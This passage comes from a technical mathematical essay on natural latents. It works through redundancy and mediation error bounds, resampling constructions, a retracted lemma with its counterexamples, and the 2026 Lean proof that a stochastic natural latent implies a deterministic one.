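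The dual total correlation is a much stronger warning sign. It is zero for the coins before conditioning on the majority, and the 1,001 leaks add up to 25.2 bits. The majority contains only 1 bit, so by the identity above, the dual total correlation given the majority is 24.2 bits, 45 times the total correlation of 0.54 bits.

In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) study this kind of structure, which they call *synergy*, meaning information in a group of variables that no smaller subset contains. They measure the balance between redundancy and synergy with the *O-information*, which equals total correlation minus dual total correlation and is negative when synergy dominates. They show that, for independent inputs and a function of them, the O-information equals minus the dual total correlation of the inputs given the output. The coins and their majority therefore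 have an O-information of −24.2 bits.

They also show that synergy tends to dominate in large, randomly drawn systems. They needed more than 1,000 random draws of eight-variable normal distributions to find one in which redundancy dominated. They then fitted models with only pairwise interactions to data from systems with higher-order structure. The models matched the original averages and covariances to within about 1% but underestimated the synergy, and the shortfall grew with the number of variables.

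These systems were synthetic, and Liardi and colleagues say it is unknown whether real ones are so heavily weighted towards synergy. Systems with an exact mediator are not, because the paper's result for such models makes the O-information equal to the total correlation of the observables when the mediator is included as a variable, and total correlation is never negative. But a researcher looking for a mediator doesn't yet know whether one exists, so passing a test on pairs is weak evidence.

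### How fast the errors must fall

For the theorem to guarantee agreement in a large system, the sum of the redundancy errors must be small. If the errors are all about the same size, each must fall faster than 1/n. A rate of 1/n is not enough, because if each of n independent bits has an entropy of c/n, a constant and a full copy of the bits differ by c bits, however large n is. The majority's error falls only like 1/√n, so its bound gets worse with more coins.

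The requirement on mediation is even harder to meet. The total mediation error must also fall faster than 1/n, so the error per variable must fall faster than 1/n². In a uniform material, the total tends to grow with n, so the theorem gives no guarantee for large n. The check-bit example rules out a better general bound in terms of total mediation error, although a particular material may behave much better than the worst case.

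Repeated measurements of one quantity fall exactly on the 1/n boundary. In the test with 24 noisy measurements in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, leaving out one measurement loses 0.030 bits of information about the quantity, and the 24 errors add up to 0.73 bits. With more measurements of the same kind, each error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sum settles at 0.72 bits, so the bound neither grows nor falls to zero.

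The errors also depend on the precise choice of latent, and a small numerical difference can determine whether they shrink at all. Wentworth and Lorell consider replacing the unknown bias of a die with the average frequencies of its faces over all the rolls. The two are nearly equal when there are many rolls, but someone who knows the exact frequencies and all the rolls except one can work out the missing roll. Similarly, the exact number of heads among 1,001 fair coins has a redundancy error of 1 bit per coin, compared with 0.025 bits for the majority.

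### When any k observables suffice

Strong and weak redundancy both require that any k of the n observables leave at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ'. Strong redundancy requires this for k = 1, and weak redundancy requires it for k = n−1. A smaller k makes the condition stricter.

A bound for every k follows from the one for weak redundancy. Split the observables into m groups of at most n−k each. Leaving out any one group still leaves at least k observables, so Λ' satisfies weak redundancy over the groups. Treating each group as a single variable cannot increase the mediation error. Therefore

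H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ (m−1)ε_med + mε_red,

where m is n/(n−k), rounded up. The bound depends on the share of the observables that one can leave out, rather than on n itself. If any 90% of them suffice, it is 9ε_med + 10ε_red for a thousand observables or a billion. Once k is at most n/2, two groups are enough and the bound is the dimension-free one for two observables.

The table applies this to both examples. The bounds are for n = 1,000. The last two columns give the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits.

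| Observables left out | Bound on H(Λ'∣Λ) | List of 1,000 rare failures | Majority of 1,001 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999ε_med + 1,000ε_red | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 99ε_med + 100ε_red | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 9ε_med + 10ε_red | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 500 | ε_med + 2ε_red | 5.7 | 0.72 |

The bound for the list of failures equals the true value, 11.4 bits, in every row. A stricter condition doesn't improve the bound, but it does reveal the problem. Leaving out one observable gives errors that tend to zero in both examples as n grows, but leaving out 10% gives an error that stays at about 0.33 bits for the majority and grows like log n for the list. Leaving out a fixed share of the observables is therefore a much better test than leaving out one.

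Information theorists have also graded information by group size. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) measures how much can be disclosed about a target variable without revealing anything about any group of m variables. The values for m from 0 to n form an ordered series, which the paper calls the backbone. Unlike redundancy over any k observables, which is information that every group of k reveals, the backbone concerns information that small groups leave hidden.

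Ordinary concepts probably fall somewhere in the middle of the scale. One example is Wentworth's suggested condition that a dog be recognisable from a random 2% of its atoms, which need not hold for every subset. If the average uncertainty over random subsets of that size is ε_red, two disjoint subsets chosen at random have an average combined uncertainty of 2ε_red, so at least one such pair has a combined uncertainty of at most 2ε_red. Applying the two-variable theorem to that pair gives ε_med + 2ε_red, however many atoms the dog has.

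## Grouping variables, and the error that more data do not remove

The usual remedy for a bound that grows with the number of observables is to group them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables, the first 500 rolls and the last 500. Each half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the two-variable theorem applies and the factor of 1,000 disappears. They expect this to give much better error bounds, and it does if Bob's latent mediates imperfectly. But when the shared quantity is continuous, like the bias of a die, the redundancy error of each half approaches a fixed positive number of bits as the number of rolls grows.

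A continuous quantity has infinite deterministic error, so only the stochastic errors are useful for it. The two-variable proof carries over to them. If Alice's and Bob's latents are independent given the observables, then

I(ΛA;X1,X2|ΛB) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med belongs to Bob's latent and ε_red to Alice's.

### Twenty-four noisy readings

The test with 24 noisy readings in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* is simple enough to work out by hand. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. For the measured quantity θ it starts at 1, and each reading, whose noise has variance 0.25, adds 4, so k readings give a precision of 1 + 4k. A normal variable loses half a bit of entropy each time its precision doubles. Someone with k readings would therefore gain

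½ log₂ [(1 + 4n)/(1 + 4k)] bits

about θ from seeing all n. For n = 24, this reproduces the errors of 2.139 bits for a single reading and 0.030 bits for 23 readings. For half the readings it gives ½ log₂(97/49) = 0.493 bits.

The table gives the errors, in bits, as n grows. The relative error is the error of one half divided by the information that the two halves share.

| n | Error from one reading | Error from n−1 readings, times n | Error from half the readings | Information the halves share | Relative error |
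|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.14 | 0.729 | 0.493 | 2.31 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4.82 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 4.98 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.80 | 0.721 | 0.500 | 9.97 | 5% |

As n increases, the error from one reading grows like ½ log₂ n, so strong redundancy over single readings gets worse, while the error from half the readings approaches half a bit.

### Half a bit per parameter

Doubling the data reduces the margin of error by a factor of √2, so the second half of the data contains half a bit of information about θ that the first half lacks. This is true whether the number of readings grows from 12 to 24 or from half a million to a million.

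When ε_red is half a bit and mediation is exact, the bound for two groups is 1 bit. A better proof could at most halve this bound, because the gap can reach half a bit. This happens if Bob's latent is a copy of the first half of the readings, which mediates exactly between the halves. Alice's θ then adds half a bit to what he knows. The gap is about the same if Bob also chooses θ, because each agent's latent is then a separate draw from the same distribution given the readings. With 24 readings, Alice's draw adds 0.496 bits to Bob's.

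The two draws still converge in value. They typically differ by 0.14 with 24 readings and by 0.0007 with a million. As the number of readings grows, the missing half bit concerns finer digits of θ, so it matters less to anyone who needs θ only to a fixed precision.

With several parameters, the errors add up. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, compared the true distribution of n observations with the one a Bayesian predicts by averaging over the unknown parameters. For d parameters, the relative entropy between the two is (d/2) log n plus a constant. Clarke (1989), in *Asymptotic cumulative risk and Bayes risk under entropy loss, with applications*, had already proved that the same form holds for the relative entropy averaged over the prior, which equals the information the observations give about the parameters. Takeuchi and Barron (2024),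 in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, restate the worst-case version as (d/2) log(n/2πe) plus a constant that does not depend on n. This version covers fairly general families of independent observations, provided the parameters stay away from the edge of their range.

The redundancy error of one half is the information in n observations minus the information in n/2. The constants cancel, which leaves (d/2) log₂ 2, or d/2 bits. A six-sided die has five free parameters because its six probabilities must add up to 1, so each group of 500 rolls has a redundancy error of about 2.5 bits. The bound for the two groups is about 5 bits.

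Five bits is less worrying when compared with the information the groups share. If all biases are equally likely at first, the two groups of 500 rolls share roughly 13 bits, so the relative error is about a fifth. The shared information grows like (d/2) log₂ n while the error stays at d/2, so the relative error shrinks like 1/log₂ n for any number of parameters. This is very slow, because halving the relative error requires squaring the number of observations.

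Other kinds of data behave differently. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, study how much a sample of length N reveals about the entire future of the process that produced it. They illustrate the possibilities with three simulated chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down:

- If only neighbouring spins interact, with a fixed strength, the information stays finite.
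- If the strength changes every 400,000 spins, an observer can learn the current value, and the information grows like log N.
- If distant spins interact too, there is always more to learn, and the information grows like a power of N.

When a set of parameters makes the observations independent, this predictive information equals the information the sample gives about the parameters. The redundancy error of one half of the sample is then the increase in that information as the sample grows from N/2 to N. If the information approaches a finite limit, as it does when the parameter has only a few possible values, the error falls to zero. If the information grows like N^α, with α between 0 and 1, the error grows at the same rate, and the relative error approaches a constant, which is 71% for α = ½. Bialek and colleagues suggest that many real learning problems belong to this class, and see hints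 that language does too. If so, more data would not improve the guarantee for these problems, even in relative terms.

### What grouping gains

The bound for weak redundancy over m groups is (m−1)ε_med + mε_red. For one smooth parameter and plenty of data, the error from leaving out one of m equal groups is ½ log₂ [m/(m−1)] bits.

| Groups | Error from leaving out one group | Redundancy part of the bound | Factor on Bob's mediation error |
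|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.76 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.72 | 999 |

If Bob's latent mediates exactly, grouping makes the bound slightly worse. For the die, the bound rises from about 3.6 bits with 1,000 separate rolls to 5 bits with two groups. The benefit of grouping appears only in the last column. A total mediation error of 0.01 bits in Bob's latent can add as much as 9.99 bits to the bound for separate rolls, but at most 0.01 bits to the bound for two groups. Two groups give the best bound unless Bob's mediation error is below about 0.12 bits per parameter.

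### Rounding the parameter

Alice could round θ and use the label of the interval, or bin, that contains it as her latent. This makes the deterministic errors finite, and wide bins make them small because the data then leave little doubt about which bin is correct. But the position of θ within its bin still affects both halves of the data, so the label leaves some of the dependence between them unexplained, and wider bins leave more.

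The next table shows the trade-off for equal bins and many readings. Bin widths are in multiples of the standard error of an estimate from half the data, and errors are in bits.

| Bin width | Redundancy error | Mediation error | ε_med + 2ε_red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.004 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 1.66 | 1.99 |

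When bins are already wide, doubling their width halves the redundancy error and adds almost one bit to the mediation error. If both agents use bins of the same width, the bound is lowest at a width of about six standard errors, where it is 1.47 bits. The table is the same for any large n because its values depend only on the ratio of bin width to standard error.

If Alice keeps her bins fixed while the data accumulate, the standard error shrinks, so rows further down the table apply to her. Her redundancy error falls like 1/√n, while her mediation error grows like ½ log₂ n. The median in the coin example is this kind of rounding with only two bins, which is why it had a redundancy error of 0.058 bits but left 2.9 bits of dependence unexplained.

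Whether this matters depends on what Alice wants. Her own mediation error does not appear in the bound on translating her latent into Bob's terms. If she cares only about a coarse question, such as whether the coin favours heads, a coarse latent is enough, and more data do remove the error. But such a latent no longer explains the data, so she loses the guarantee in the other direction, that her latent determines any redundant latent of Bob's.

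A result on data compression also shows that bins cannot be much wider than the standard error if the label is to replace the data. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, show that approximately reconstructing the distribution of n samples requires about n^(d/2) labels, or (d/2) log₂ n bits. A grid with spacing proportional to 1/√n provides about this many labels. The rate is the same even if the error is allowed to stay above zero as n grows.

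### Computing a latent by resampling

In the examples so far, someone proposed a latent and then checked it. The resampling post gives a way to compute one from the distribution of the observables alone:

1. For each i, draw a new value X'i from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables.
2. Collect the new values into one latent, X' = (X'1, ..., X'n).

For three groups of 500 die rolls, resampling group 1 means estimating the bias from groups 2 and 3, choosing a bias at random in line with that estimate, and using it to generate 500 new rolls. The same procedure then gives new rolls for groups 2 and 3, each with its own random choice of bias. If a natural latent exists, every observable contains the latent's value and its own noise, and resampling preserves the value while replacing the noise.

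For this latent, strong redundancy implies mediation. X'i and Xi have the same joint distribution with the other observables, so H(X−i|X'i) = H(X−i|Xi). Therefore

I(Xi;X−i|X') ≤ H(X−i|X'i) − H(X−i|X',Xi) = I(X';X−i|Xi).

The left side is the part of the dependence between Xi and the other variables that X' does not explain, and the right side is the redundancy error of X'.

The post then proves that X' is never much worse than the best latent. If any latent Λ over three observables has errors ε_med and ε_red, the strong redundancy error of X' is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. In terms of conditional mutual information, the proof is as follows:

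1. Given X1, the other two observables are nearly independent: I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ I(X2;Λ|X1) + I(X2;X3|Λ,X1) ≤ ε_red + ε_med. The same holds for any ordering of the three.
2. This remains true with X'3 in place of X3, because the two have the same joint distribution with X1 and X2. It follows that any two observables reveal X' to within 2(ε_med + ε_red) of what all three reveal.
3. X' therefore satisfies weak redundancy, and the bound for three observables applies. Given Λ, X' adds at most 2ε_med + 3 × 2(ε_med + ε_red) = 8ε_med + 6ε_red bits about the observables.
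4. A single observable reveals Λ to within ε_red, so it reveals X' to within 8ε_med + 7ε_red.

The diagrams in the post count one more ε_med.

In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell retracted a theorem with a similar name, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, about a different operation that redraws a latent Λ from a single observable. They had claimed that this raises the redundancy error by at most a factor of nine. Their proof scaled all the errors down towards zero and then replaced relative entropy with a second-order approximation. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood pointed out that the scaling shrinks the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the approximation never becomes accurate. They found a counterexample with a factor above ten, and later a family of counterexamples in which the factor has no upper limit. The retraction does not affect the proof for X',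 which needs only the chain rule and the exact match between the distributions of X'i and Xi.

Another limitation is that the constants 9 and 7 apply only to three observables, but the post uses them for all 24 readings. It finds a redundancy error of 2.131 bits for X', slightly lower than the 2.139 bits for θ, and concludes that no latent for this system has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. But the formula can fail for 24 observables. One counterexample is a set of 24 random bits that always contains an even number of ones. A constant latent has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 1 bit, so the formula would limit the error of X' to 9 bits. Any 23 of the bits determine the last one, so resampling reproduces all of them exactly. X' is then a full copy of the data, and a single bit leaves 22 bits of it unknown, which exceeds the 9-bit limit.

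The first step of the proof alone gives a better test, which works for any number of observables. For any latent, the information that two groups of observables share given any one of the others cannot exceed ε_med + ε_red. In the experiment, a group of 11 readings and a group of 12 share 1.21 bits given the remaining reading, so ε_med + ε_red must be at least 1.21 bits for any latent with strong redundancy over single readings.

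This test also shows that some error remains with any latent, not just with θ or equal bins. If plenty of data from a model with d smooth parameters are divided into three equal groups, two of the groups share (d/2) log₂(4/3) bits given the third, or about 0.21 bits per parameter. The errors of any latent over these three groups, rounded or not, add up to at least that much.

The resampling construction is probably mainly useful for ruling out better latents. When a commenter on the post asks about finding natural latents in Llama, a large language model, an author replies that people will typically find a candidate signal inside the model by whatever method works, then check whether it satisfies the conditions.

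### Choosing the groups

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observables. This assumption is easy to satisfy if Bob's latent mediates between all the individual measurements, because it then mediates at least as well between any groups of them that Alice chooses on her own. If his latent mediates only between groups he chose, it may not mediate between hers.

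Suppose two thermometers, each with its own calibration error, take readings of the same water over two days while the temperature stays constant. If Alice groups the readings by thermometer, the groups have only the temperature in common. If Bob groups them by day, the calibration errors also appear in both groups, so his latent must account for them. Alice's latent, the temperature, does not mediate between Bob's groups and need not determine his latent.

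A poor grouping can also hide a shared variable completely. In the earlier example, X1 and X2 are copies of one fair bit, and X3 and X4 are copies of another. The groups {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} share nothing, so a constant is a perfect natural latent, whereas the groups {X1, X3} and {X2, X4} share both bits. A random division into halves will put copies of a widely repeated feature in both halves, but it has only about an even chance of doing so for a feature that appears twice.

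Each group must also be large enough to reveal the latent. A single flip left Carol with 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether her coin favours heads, but a group of 1,000 flips leaves 0.041 bits. This uncertainty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the group size, so reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 17,000 flips in each group.

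## Replacing a noisy shared latent with a deterministic one

For two large groups of readings of a continuous quantity θ, the stochastic errors of θ add up to about 1 bit. Rounding θ to the best equal bins gives a deterministic latent whose errors add up to 1.47 bits, so removing the noise adds only about half a bit of error in this case. If every noisy natural latent had a deterministic substitute of similar quality, Alice could look for a noisy one and still get the stronger guarantee.

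Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee that one agent's latent is a function of the other's, but private noise rules this out. The uniqueness result in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also depends on the deterministic conditions.

Noisy latents are easier to find, though. For two observables, the stochastic conditions require any two of Λ, X1 and X2 to be nearly independent given the third. A researcher with a large data set can therefore search for three measured variables with this property and use any one as a latent for the other two. If each measurement contains its own noise, none of them is close to deterministic.

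In the exact case, the block label is always such a substitute. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar holds approximately, and in 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. The conjecture compares two sums of errors:

- stochastic sum of Λ: I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)
- deterministic sum of Γ: I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

Lorell eventually proved the result in this form: there is a constant C such that, for any X1, X2 and Λ, some function Γ of the observables has a deterministic sum at most C times the stochastic sum of Λ.

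### Two bits that usually agree

Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree 11% of the time. Each bit leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information is half a bit. The table compares three deterministic latents with a noisy one. The noisy latent copies X1 with probability 45%, copies X2 with probability 45%, and is otherwise a fresh coin flip, with no record of which case occurred. All errors are in bits. The table uses the stochastic redundancy error for the noisy latent and the deterministic redundancy error for the others.

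| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 and 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.009 | 0.250 and 0.250 | 0.509 |
| Noisy mixture | 0.070 | 0.103 and 0.103 | 0.275 |

No deterministic latent Γ has a sum below 0.500. The four combinations of X1 and X2 form a 2 × 2 table, and each row or column in which Γ takes two different values adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors. If Γ is not constant, it must change value at least twice on the way round the four cells to return to its starting value, so its redundancy errors total at least 0.5 bits. If Γ is constant, its mediation error is 0.5 bits.

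The noisy mixture does better by a factor of 1.82, so C must be at least that large. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen ran long numerical searches over pairs of bits, and the worst ratio they found was also 1.82. With three values per observable, their reliable results clustered around 1.79. They came close to a proof for fair bits. They found a formula for a candidate for the best noisy latent and showed that no small change improves it, but they did not rule out that a very different latent does better.

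The example also rules out proving the general case by dropping the latent's low-order digits. That works when the latent is the bias of a coin, because those digits are mostly noise. The latent in the noisy mixture has only two values, so it has no low-order digits to drop, and each observable still leaves 0.467 bits of uncertainty about it.

### A simple bound, and why it is not enough

The first two rows of the table are available for any pair of observables. The only error of a constant is I(X1;X2), and the only error of a copy of X1 is H(X1|X2). So there is always a deterministic latent with a sum of at most

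min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

Harwood and Gillen found numerically that the best deterministic latent for two bits is often very close to this bound. They hoped to show that the stochastic sum is always at least some fixed fraction of the bound, which would have proved the conjecture.

But a commenter on their post found a case where this fails. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. All three quantities in the bound equal k bits, and k can be arbitrarily large, yet the shared first half is an exact natural latent. A general proof needs a latent that isolates the shared part of the observables, which neither a constant nor a full copy does.

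Harwood and Gillen also tried treating noisy latents as random mixtures of deterministic ones. Because relative entropy is convex, the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average error of its components. This gives an upper bound on the noisy latent's error, but the conjecture requires a lower bound. The reverse inequalities they tried contain a factor that goes to infinity as one component's share of the mixture goes to zero.

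*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests choosing Γ by its information content. Suppose that Γ is a function of the observables, that its entropy equals I(Λ;X1,X2), and that it shares as much information with each observable as Λ does. Its mediation error is then the same as that of Λ. The post shows that its deterministic redundancy errors are at most twice the largest stochastic error of Λ. In fact they don't rise at all, since

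H(Γ|X1) = H(Γ) − I(Γ;X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1).

The post leaves open whether such a Γ always exists. It does not exist for the two bits above, because the noisy mixture carries 0.635 bits of information about them and no function of two bits has that entropy. The idea could still work if Γ only has to preserve the information approximately, but that requires a bound on how much information Γ loses, and finding such a bound is the original problem.

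### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell published their first proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It started from a latent whose three stochastic errors were each at most ε and arrived at a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9ε. The proof had two parts:

1. Redraw the latent from X2 alone. The new latent Λ* adds nothing to what X2 reveals about X1's share of it, so I(Λ*;X1|X2) = 0. According to the lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the other errors rise to at most 9ε.
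2. Keep that condition exact and improve Λ* until neither of its other two errors can fall without the other rising. Then merge any values that the observables cannot distinguish.

The second part uses calculus. At the optimum, the derivatives of the errors satisfy an equation in which a term that depends only on X1 and a term that depends only on X2 add up to zero for every outcome, so both terms must be constant. This means that if two values of the latent are possible for the same outcome, the odds between them are the same for every outcome. The observables therefore don't help distinguish them, and merging the two values raises none of the errors. After all such mergers, each outcome allows only one value, and the latent is a function of X2. Because the latent then has no private noise, its deterministic errors equal its stochastic ones.

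This argument requires a latent that satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and only the first part supplied such a latent. Numerical searches for the best latent without that requirement often ended at latents whose values could not be merged in this way.

The factor of nine came from applying the triangle inequality to distances and then squaring the result. When two distributions are close, their relative entropy is approximately twice the squared distance between the square roots of their probabilities. The proof used a path with three legs, each at most √ε long in suitable units. The distance between the endpoints is therefore at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives an error of at most 9ε.

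The scaling step that Harwood and Gillen faulted was meant to reach the regime where this approximation holds. It makes the latent blank except with a small probability z, so that probabilities p and q become zp and zq. For small z, the contribution to relative entropy, in nats, is about

z[p ln(p/q) − p + q],

while the approximation gives 2z(√p − √q)². The ratio between the two does not depend on z. If p is one half and q is nearly zero, the approximation stays near z, but the true value is much larger and has no upper limit as q shrinks.

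Harwood and Gillen found the flaw after about 20 hours working through the proof. Their counterexamples put almost all the probability on a single outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples earlier and dismissed them as numerical error.

A rare fault in a machine gives a simple example of the same kind. The fault occurs with probability 2δ on any given day. X2 records every fault, X1 misses half of them at random, and Λ is a copy of X1. The mediation error is zero, one redundancy error is zero, and the other is 2δ bits. Now redraw the latent from X2. On a day with a fault, Λ* records it with probability one half, independently of whether X1 did. Someone who sees no fault in X1 gives Λ* a probability of about δ/2 of recording one. If they then see a fault in X2, this jumps to one half. For small δ, the new redundancy error is

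I(Λ*;X2|X1) ≈ (δ/2)(log₂(1/δ) + 0.44) bits.

This is 5 times the original error when δ is one in a million and 10 times when it is one in a trillion. The ratio keeps growing as δ shrinks. (The lemma assumed that every combination of X1 and X2 has positive probability, but a tiny probability for the missing combination changes almost nothing.)

The mediation error in this example is zero, so the lemma fails even with an added mediation condition. The example does not contradict the conjecture, because Λ is already a function of X1 and is therefore its own deterministic substitute. The failure comes entirely from redrawing Λ.

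### The lemma that survived

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result, which they posted in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Let P be the distribution of X1, X2 and Λ. Keep the two observables as they are and redraw the latent in one of three ways:

- Q draws it from X1.
- S draws it from X2.
- R uses X2 to draw a fresh value of X1, then draws the latent from that value.

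The first two have familiar errors, D(P‖Q) = I(Λ;X2|X1) and D(P‖S) = I(Λ;X1|X2). The lemma states that the chain costs no more than its two links together:

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof takes two steps.

1. D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The difference between D(P‖R) and D(P‖S) is the average under P of log(S(Λ|X2)/R(Λ|X2)). This logarithm depends only on X2 and Λ, whose joint distribution is the same under S as under P, so the average equals D(S‖R).
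2. D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). For a given X2, S is the average of P(Λ|X1,X2) over the possible values of X1, and R is the average of P(Λ|X1) with the same weights. Averaging two sets of distributions with the same weights cannot increase the relative entropy between them.

The same steps work for longer chains. If the latent passes through k observables in turn, the total error is at most the sum of k redundancy errors. Numerical tests showed that a more general version, for arbitrary diagrams, is false.

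This lemma does not replace the broken one, because it measures every error from the true distribution P, while the broken lemma measures the error from S. In the machine example, Λ is a copy of X1, so under P a fault in Λ never occurs without a fault in X1. A chain can therefore make that combination extremely unlikely without increasing D(P‖R), or the same quantity with X1 and X2 exchanged. Under S, however, the combination has probability δ/2, and each occurrence adds a large amount to the error.

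### From 1771 to 96

In August 2026, Lorell settled the conjecture for two observables with a proof that gives C = 1771. Lorell had spent about a month getting large language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Others soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96, again with language models doing much of the work. Another researcher had independently stated the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and the proof also covers that version.

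Tests during the work on the proof suggested that the best constant C was about 1.838, slightly more than Harwood and Gillen's 1.82. But a later construction shows that C is at least 1.948, so it lies between 1.948 and 96.

C does not depend on how many values the observables can take. X1 could be 500 rolls of a die, with 6⁵⁰⁰ possible values, or half the molecules in a container of gas. With two blocks, the same constant applies whether each block contains one variable or a billion. If C grew with the number of values, even logarithmically, it would bring back the dependence on system size that grouping removes.

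The size of C still matters. If each stochastic error is at most ε, the stochastic errors sum to at most 3ε. With C = 96, the deterministic errors sum to at most 288ε. By the mediator theorem, the uncertainty about Alice's substitute given Bob's latent is at most 288ε bits plus Bob's mediation error. To get the 288ε term down to 0.1 bits, Alice needs each stochastic error to be at most about 0.0003 bits.

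For smooth parameters, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes. A constant latent already has a deterministic sum of I(X1;X2), so the theorem improves on it only if the stochastic sum is less than I(X1;X2)/C. Two groups of readings of θ share about ½ log₂ n bits, while the stochastic sum of θ stays near 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem starts to beat the constant latent at around 6 × 10⁵⁷ readings, whereas 16 would be enough if C were 2. Rounding θ by hand does far better, so a good deterministic latent exists here, but the theorem's bound is too weak to guarantee it.

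The proof also doesn't show how to construct Γ. Alice can try all 15 ways to group the four outcomes when each observable has two values, but with ten values each, the 100 outcomes can be grouped in more than 10¹¹⁵ ways, which is too many to try. Lorell hopes for a constructive proof and a single-digit constant, partly because a nearly tight proof would probably explain why the result holds, which the present one does not.

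### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One might prefer a stricter theorem, in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ and its redundancy errors are larger by at most a constant factor. The two bits that disagree 11% of the time rule this out. Let Λ be a copy of X1 with probability w, and blank the rest of the time. Then

I(X1;X2|Λ) = (1 − w) × 0.5, I(Λ;X1|X2) = w × 0.5, and I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0.

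For w = 0.01, Λ has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is just over the limit. Every other function of the bits has redundancy errors of at least 0.5 bits, 100 times those of Λ. In general this factor is 1/w, which grows without bound as w approaches 0, so no constant factor is large enough for every w.

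The problem arises because a private coin lets a noisy latent be anywhere between a constant and a full copy, while a function of two bits has only a few options. It disappears if each error may double. If w is at most ½, the constant latent has at most twice the mediation error of Λ and no redundancy error. If w is larger, a copy of X1 has less than twice the redundancy error of Λ. So this example does not rule out a theorem with a constant factor on each kind of error separately. Adding the two errors also removes the problem, because Λ and the constant latent then both have a total error of exactly 0.5 bits.

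The sum is a reasonable measure if Alice cares equally about both kinds of error. If she cares ten times as much about mediation, she can still apply the theorem to the weighted sum, but the constant is ten times larger.

Judged by largest single error, the best deterministic latent for the two bits is whether both are 1. Its largest error is 0.250 bits and the noisy mixture's is 0.103, so the ratio is 2.4 instead of 1.82. Constants for the sum and for the largest error are therefore not interchangeable, which is easy to miss because the failed proof used the largest error and the successful one uses the sum.

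### More than two observables

A later Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. Its first version applied only to weak redundancy, and it now covers strong redundancy and every level in between.

For strong redundancy, the theorem for two observables already gives a bound that does not grow with the number of observables. Let Λ be a noisy latent with total mediation error ε_med, and suppose that, given any single observable Xi, the others add at most ε of information about Λ, so that I(Λ;X−i|Xi) ≤ ε.

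1. Some pair of observables has a mediation error of at most ε_med/(n−1). Call them X1 and X2. The theorem gives a function Γ of this pair whose deterministic sum is at most C[ε_med/(n−1) + 2ε].
2. Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and both nearly determine Γ. By the mediator theorem, H(Γ|Λ) is at most ε_med/(n−1) plus that sum.
3. For every i, H(Γ|Xi) = I(Γ;Λ|Xi) + H(Γ|Λ,Xi). The first term is at most ε, because Γ is a function of the observables and so cannot share more with Λ than they do. The second is at most H(Γ|Λ).

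Putting these together gives

H(Γ|Xi) ≤ (C+1) ε_med/(n−1) + (2C+1) ε.

Every observable in the system therefore nearly determines Γ, including those not used to choose it. The bound depends on the mediation error per variable, so it does not rise with n in a uniform material. It is still large at C = 96, where a mediation error of 0.005 bits per variable contributes about 0.49 bits, compared with 0.015 bits at C = 2.

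Γ must also mediate to be a natural latent for the whole system. The identity for total correlation used earlier shows that its mediation error per variable is at most (C+1)ε_med/(n−1) + (2C+3)ε. The total mediation error can still grow in proportion to n because of the original latent's redundancy error, but this does not weaken the bound on translating Alice's latent into Bob's terms.

Under weak redundancy, the argument fails at the first step, because every pair of observables may reveal little about Λ. If any half of the observables is enough to reveal Λ, Alice can apply the theorem to two halves and keep the same C. If she has to see all but one observable, she needs the bound that depends on n.

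Even a perfect conversion would not make weakly redundant latents agree. In the 1,000-machine example, the constant and the list of failures are both already functions of the observables, so there is no noise to remove, yet they differ by 11.4 bits.

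## Approximate sufficiency as the sample grows

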